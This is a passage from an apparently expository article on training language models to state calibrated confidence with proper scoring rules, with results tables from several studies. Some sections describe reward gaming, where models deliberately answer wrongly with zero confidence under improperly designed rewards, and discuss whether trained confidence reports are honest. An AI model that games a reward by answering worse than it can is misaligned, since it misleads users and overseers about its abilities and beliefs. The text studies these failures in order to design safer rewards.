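| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model that predicts confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier loss | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets the error was 0.21, which is still large but less than half that of the model trained for correctness alone. Training on mathematics problems gave similar results, with calibration error falling from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 elsewhere.

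The calibration error of 0.03 on HotpotQA is less impressive than it looks, because a model could get close to zero by writing 0.62 after every answer. That model's Brier loss would be about 0.24. The trained model's was 0.21, so its confidence distinguished between questions, but only modestly. A right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one about 69% of the time.

### Which rewards a model can game

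Damani and colleagues also tested the log version. In one task, the model was given up to five draws from a lottery with five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never right. With the Brier reward, the model was right 34.4% of the time. With the log reward, it learned to answer −1 with a confidence of 0 on nearly every question. On HotpotQA, however, accuracy with the log reward fell only to 59.5%, and Damani and colleagues saw no sign of deliberately wrong answers.

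Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out exactly which schemes a model can game. A right answer with confidence c earns f(c) and a wrong one earns g(c), where both functions are smooth. A scheme is open to gaming if a model can sometimes expect more by answering worse than it is able to. Tan and colleagues prove that a scheme is safe, in the sense that gaming never raises the expected reward, exactly when:

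- f′(c)/(1 − c) equals −g′(c)/c at every confidence c.
- This common value is never negative.
- As c approaches 0, f(c) is at least as large as g(c).

The common value is the weight w(c) that a proper rule gives to decisions with threshold c, so the first two conditions make honest confidence a best report. The third condition makes effort worthwhile. When confidence is honest, improving an answer's chance of being right raises the expected reward at a rate of f(c) − g(c). This gap never shrinks as c rises, so checking it near zero is enough.

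Damani and colleagues' reward only just passes, because f and g, the rewards for correct and incorrect answers, both approach 0 as the stated confidence approaches 0. If the designer doubles the Brier loss and keeps the bonus at 1, f approaches −1 while g still approaches 0. A nonsense answer then earns a higher expected reward than any answer with less than a 50% chance of being correct. With the ordinary log loss instead, that threshold is about 65%.

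The safe schemes can also be described simply in terms of quizzes. In a quiz proposed by Adam Kalai and colleagues, a correct answer scores 1 point, declining to answer scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If t is 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering has a higher expected score than declining only when confidence is above 75%. Tan and colleagues prove that every safe scheme is a weighted mixture of such quizzes with different values of t, plus a fixed amount for right answers and an equal or smaller fixed amount for wrong ones.

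They then trained small models under different schemes to see whether gaming happens in practice. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B on their version of HotpotQA, which has paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Open to gaming? | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | No | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | No | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
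| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | Yes | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | Yes | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Minus Brier loss only | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier loss, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This matches the theory, which predicts that gaming the reward helps only when the chance of being right is low. Some models ended up writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell to practically zero under both the doubled Brier loss and the log loss.

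However, a fall in accuracy doesn't prove gaming. On the same mathematics problems, one scheme that satisfies all three conditions reached only 23% to 33% accuracy, compared with 39% to 53% for rewarding correctness alone. It's also unclear why Damani and colleagues saw no gaming on HotpotQA. They suggest that gaming depends on the data and the size of the model, and theirs had more than twice as many parameters.

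Scaling down the log score can make it safe. Tan and colleagues multiplied the log loss by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, which satisfies the third condition as long as confidences stay between 1/203 and 202/203. Training with this scaled loss matched the accuracy of training for correctness alone.

They also found that models trained under different strictly proper schemes tended to err in different directions, even though all such schemes have the same best report. One family of safe schemes gives threshold t a weight proportional to 1/(1 + kt), so it penalizes a report that is slightly too high less than one that is slightly too low. Models trained with a large k were more overconfident than models trained with the Brier loss. Their reports therefore depended partly on the shape of the reward, which shouldn't happen if training had fully brought them to the best report.

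### Training the confidence tokens directly

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid reinforcement learning. The model first answers a question, and a grader marks the answer right or wrong. The method then reads the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100 as its percentage confidence, and rescales them to add up to one. If token i has probability rᵢ, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

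r₀(y − 0)² + r₁(y − 0.01)² + ... + r₁₀₀(y − 1)².

This is the average Brier loss the model would have if it drew its confidence from those probabilities. The training program can calculate the slope of this loss exactly, so it needs only one answer per question and doesn't have to sample confidences.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected loss is p(1 − p) plus the average squared distance between the sampled confidence and p. Spreading probability over several tokens therefore increases the loss, even if their average is p. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token nearest to p. If p is 0.667, the model should write 67 every time. After perfect training, averaging over the digit probabilities, as Merdjanovska and colleagues did, would therefore not give a more precise estimate of p.

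The set of tokens limits the precision of the reported probability. With 101 tokens for the percentages 0 to 100, the nearest token is at most 0.005 from the model's belief. With only the digits 0 to 9, which stand for multiples of one ninth, the error can reach about 0.056 and the extra Brier loss about 0.003. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with each set, the calibration error on HotpotQA was slightly lower with percentages (0.041) than with digits (0.061).

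Training used 2,000 questions and took about four minutes. Averaged over HotpotQA and four other datasets, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.277 to 0.108 and Ministral-8B's from 0.439 to 0.188. Qwen2.5-7B improved much less, from 0.378 to 0.287, and its error on HotpotQA itself was still 0.42. The theorem describes the lowest possible loss, and training may end well above it. Llama's accuracy also fell, from 36.2% to 33.2% on HotpotQA and from 71.1% to 66.8% on StrategyQA, whose questions require several unstated steps.

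### Confidence in the reasoning and in rival answers

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (October 2026) proposed asking the model for two confidences, a in its answer and r in the reasoning that led to it. They start from Damani and colleagues' reward and subtract a multiple of (a − r)² if the answer is right and a multiple of r² if it is wrong. High confidence in a right answer therefore earns the full reward only if confidence in the reasoning is high too.

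After training on mathematics, Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.17 on other kinds of questions, compared with 0.22 under Damani and colleagues' reward. For Qwen2.5-7B, the errors were 0.16 and 0.20. Accuracy was slightly higher for both models.

But the reward is no longer proper. If both multiples are 1, minimising the expected loss gives

a = p/(1 + p − p²) and r = pa.

An answer with an even chance of being right should then get a confidence of 0.4, and one with a 90% chance should get about 0.83. The method may improve calibration partly because lowering the reported confidence offsets the models' tendency to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions. A reader who knew the formula could recover p from a, since a rises with p, but someone who read 0.4 as the probability would underestimate the answer's chance of being right. The reward for r also depends only on whether the answer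 is right, since nobody checks the reasoning.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to give several answers at once, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier loss. In one example, the model suggests tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. If only one answer can be right, a separate formatting reward requires the confidences to add up to at most one, so the model can reserve some probability for answers it hasn't listed.

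On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be correct, a model trained to give several answers at once produced sets of three that contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average. Three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer contained 0.65 and used more than twice as many tokens. But training for several answers can make the first one less accurate. The first answer in the set was correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

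### Learning from events that have been resolved

Forecasting questions remove the main opportunity for gaming because they fix the event. A model forecasting an election can't replace it with an event that is sure not to happen. *FutureWorld* (2026) therefore rewards the model with minus the Brier loss and adds no bonus for correctness. The model searches for information about open questions and receives its reward after they resolve. An answer that isn't a valid probability scores −1, the same as being certain and wrong, so the model gains nothing by refusing to give a number. Eight consecutive days of training improved its forecasts on a fixed set of 500 questions.

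If the model must supply the answer as well as the probability, the bonus is needed again. The instructions in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) tell the model that a right answer scores −(1 − p)² and a wrong one scores −1 − p², where p is its stated confidence. This is Damani and colleagues' reward minus 1.

In *AlphaBet* (October 2026), Ye, Zhang and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. All the events happened after the model's release, so it couldn't have memorised the results. The model forecast most events on several dates, each time searching only articles published by then, and received a separate Brier reward for each date. The table gives results for questions from March to May 2026, with the Brier loss summed over all outcomes.

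| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air before training | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| GLM-4.5-Air after training | 0.626 | 0.528 |

Before training, the model was only a little better than a forecaster with no information. Ye and colleagues divide a forecaster's excess loss into two parts. The *information gap* comes from available evidence that the model didn't find, and the *reporting gap* comes from probabilities that don't fit the evidence it found. They swapped the evidence gathered by different models and found that training had narrowed both gaps. A model can therefore lower its Brier loss by searching better, with no change in how faithfully it reports.

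A proper reward can still produce miscalibrated reports. A common training algorithm takes the rewards for a group of sampled answers, subtracts their average, and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the sampled reports are all close to 0.8. Small differences between reports change the Brier loss four times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels this factor, so training proceeds as if the odds were 16 to 1 rather than 4 to 1. This pulls the reports towards 0.94, and the target rises further as the reports rise.

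Ye and colleagues derive this distortion for any number of outcomes and show that subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation is harmless. In their tests, the division worsened the probabilities but hardly changed how often the outcome rated most likely was correct, so someone monitoring only accuracy would have missed the problem. Damani and colleagues also leave out the division, as do Tan and colleagues.

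Training repeatedly on the same questions can cause another kind of overconfidence. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that forecasts can drift towards 0% or 100% after enough passes through the data. Each past event either happened or didn't, so a model that has learned the outcomes gets the best reward by reporting 0% or 100%. Strictly proper scoring rules don't prevent this, because they reward reporting an event's probability given the information available, which now includes the outcome. Stopping the training early is one remedy.

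Benchmarks can make gaming possible again. *WorldReasoner*, a forecasting benchmark from June 2026, calculates the Brier loss on multiple-choice questions only from the confidence in the selected option. A model judged only by this loss would do best by selecting an option it knew was wrong and giving it the lowest confidence the format allowed. The benchmark's accuracy and log scores would reveal this strategy, so its Brier scores should be read alongside them.

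It is also unclear whether better benchmark scores carry over to forecasting for money or in tournaments with experts. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, list both as untested for a model trained on tens of thousands of questions generated from news. They also call for using the same data and computing power to compare proper-score training with a separate program that corrects the model's probabilities afterwards.

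### Scales, clipping and decimals

A training method has to specify which confidence reports the model may write and how to handle reported probabilities of 0 and 1. In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) train a model to propose a diagnosis, state its confidence on a particularly coarse scale from 0 to 10, and then either order another test or commit to a diagnosis. The confidence reward is based on the log score. They train the diagnoses in a separate step with the correct ones as targets, which counters any drift towards deliberately wrong answers.

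| Work | What the model writes | Treatment of 0 and 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damani and colleagues | A number from 0 to 1, with no fixed number of decimals | Both allowed, since the Brier loss is never more than 1 |
| Tan and colleagues | A whole number n from 0 to 100 | n counts as (n + 0.5)/101, so the ends become about 0.005 and 0.995 |
| Li and colleagues | One token, from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 9 | Both allowed |
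| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | A number from 0 to 10 | Clipped, because the log loss would be infinite |
| Ye and colleagues | A probability for every outcome | Both allowed for the Brier loss, with a minimum probability in the log loss |

There are two ways to clip a log score. Tan and colleagues' conversion moves the report itself away from 0 and 1, so the probabilities of "right" and "wrong" still add up to one, and the model just has a slightly smaller range of reports to choose from. The other way is to leave the report unchanged and put a floor under the probability inside the logarithm. Ye and colleagues point out that the log score is then no longer exactly proper.

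For example, suppose the floor is 0.01 and an event has a 2% chance. An honest report has an expected log loss of about 0.098. A report of 0 has no loss if the event doesn't happen. If it does, the floor limits the loss to 4.6 instead of infinity, so the expected loss is about 0.092. With this floor, a forecaster who thinks the chance is below about 2.7% does best by reporting 0, as if the event were impossible.

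None of these methods gives much incentive to report extra decimals. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, a confidence that is off by 0.01 lowers the expected reward by only 0.0001, the same kind of weak incentive that a large utility gap indicates.

### Whether a low loss shows an honest report

Training selects reports that score well on the training questions. A model might achieve low loss by learning to write 0.2 when a paragraph seems to be missing and 0.9 for easy trivia, even if those numbers don't match the internal quantity that determines when it hedges, checks its work or declines to act.

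Li and colleagues trained Llama to state confidence in answers written by GPT-4o. Across five datasets, Llama's average calibration error was 0.097, while GPT-4o's own was 0.164. Llama can't observe what happens inside GPT-4o, so a model can get a good score for confidence in an answer without access to the process that produced it. Llama could still be honestly reporting what it believes about GPT-4o. But a model trained to state confidence in its own answers might likewise be judging the question without drawing on the process that produced its answer.

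A model can also be well calibrated by accident. Damani and colleagues found that the model trained only for correctness reported 85% to 100% confidence on every dataset. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, because all the models got about 90% of those right.

If the model's percentages come from information it uses generally, the benefits of training should carry over to other questions and formats, whereas a trick tied to the training questions should fail there. Li and colleagues trained Llama on percentages and then asked it for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence. The chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one averaged 0.65, up from 0.57 before training. They also asked the model to express its uncertainty in its own words, and had GPT-4o convert phrases such as "I'm fairly certain" into percentages. The calibration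 error of these phrases fell from 0.191 to 0.148. Training never scored such phrases, so the model must have learned more than which numeral to write.

Other experiments support the reply less strongly. Damani and colleagues removed the stated confidence from their model's output and trained classifiers to predict from the remaining text whether the answer was right. Small classifiers did better with the model's written analysis of its uncertainty than with ordinary reasoning, so the analysis contains useful information, but the largest classifier did about equally well with either. When the trained model skipped the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the written analysis.

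Li and colleagues also had models revise answers whose stated confidence was below 50%, and their trained model's accuracy improved the most. Because the instructions tied the decision to revise to the stated confidence, this shows that the stated confidence is useful but not that the model would have relied on it unprompted.

Some failures of honesty can be detected without knowing any outcomes. If only one of several answers can be right, an agent's probabilities for them must not add up to more than one. Suppose an agent gives three rival answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and buys a ticket on each at that price. If each ticket pays 1 when its answer is right, the agent spends 1.40 and gets back at most 1. Related forecasts can also be checked against each other. The probability that an event happens by June must not exceed the probability that it happens by December, and the probabilities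 that it does and doesn't happen must add up to one.

Damani and colleagues sampled many answers to each question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. After training with the Brier loss, the totals for HotpotQA clustered around 1. On unfamiliar datasets they often exceeded 1, though by less than for the model trained on correctness alone. When the total exceeds 1, the confidences can't all be the credences of a single coherent agent.

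Passing such a test is weaker evidence about a model's beliefs if training rewarded the model for passing. Puri and colleagues' format reward requires the probabilities of rival answers to add up to at most one, whatever the model believes. One version of Ye and colleagues' forecaster keeps a notebook of its current beliefs and is rewarded in part for making the notebook match its forecast. In either case, consistency shows that the model has learned the format.

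Choices that training hasn't rewarded would be better evidence of whether a model's reports are honest. Smolin and Wilder compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions, and Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence affects when a model declines to answer. Researchers could run the same experiments before and after confidence training, using decisions that didn't affect the reward. If the model's reports predicted those decisions better after training than before, training would have brought the reports closer to something the model acts on. If only the Brier loss improved, the model would have become better at forecasting its own errors, but researchers still wouldn't know whether its reports were honest.
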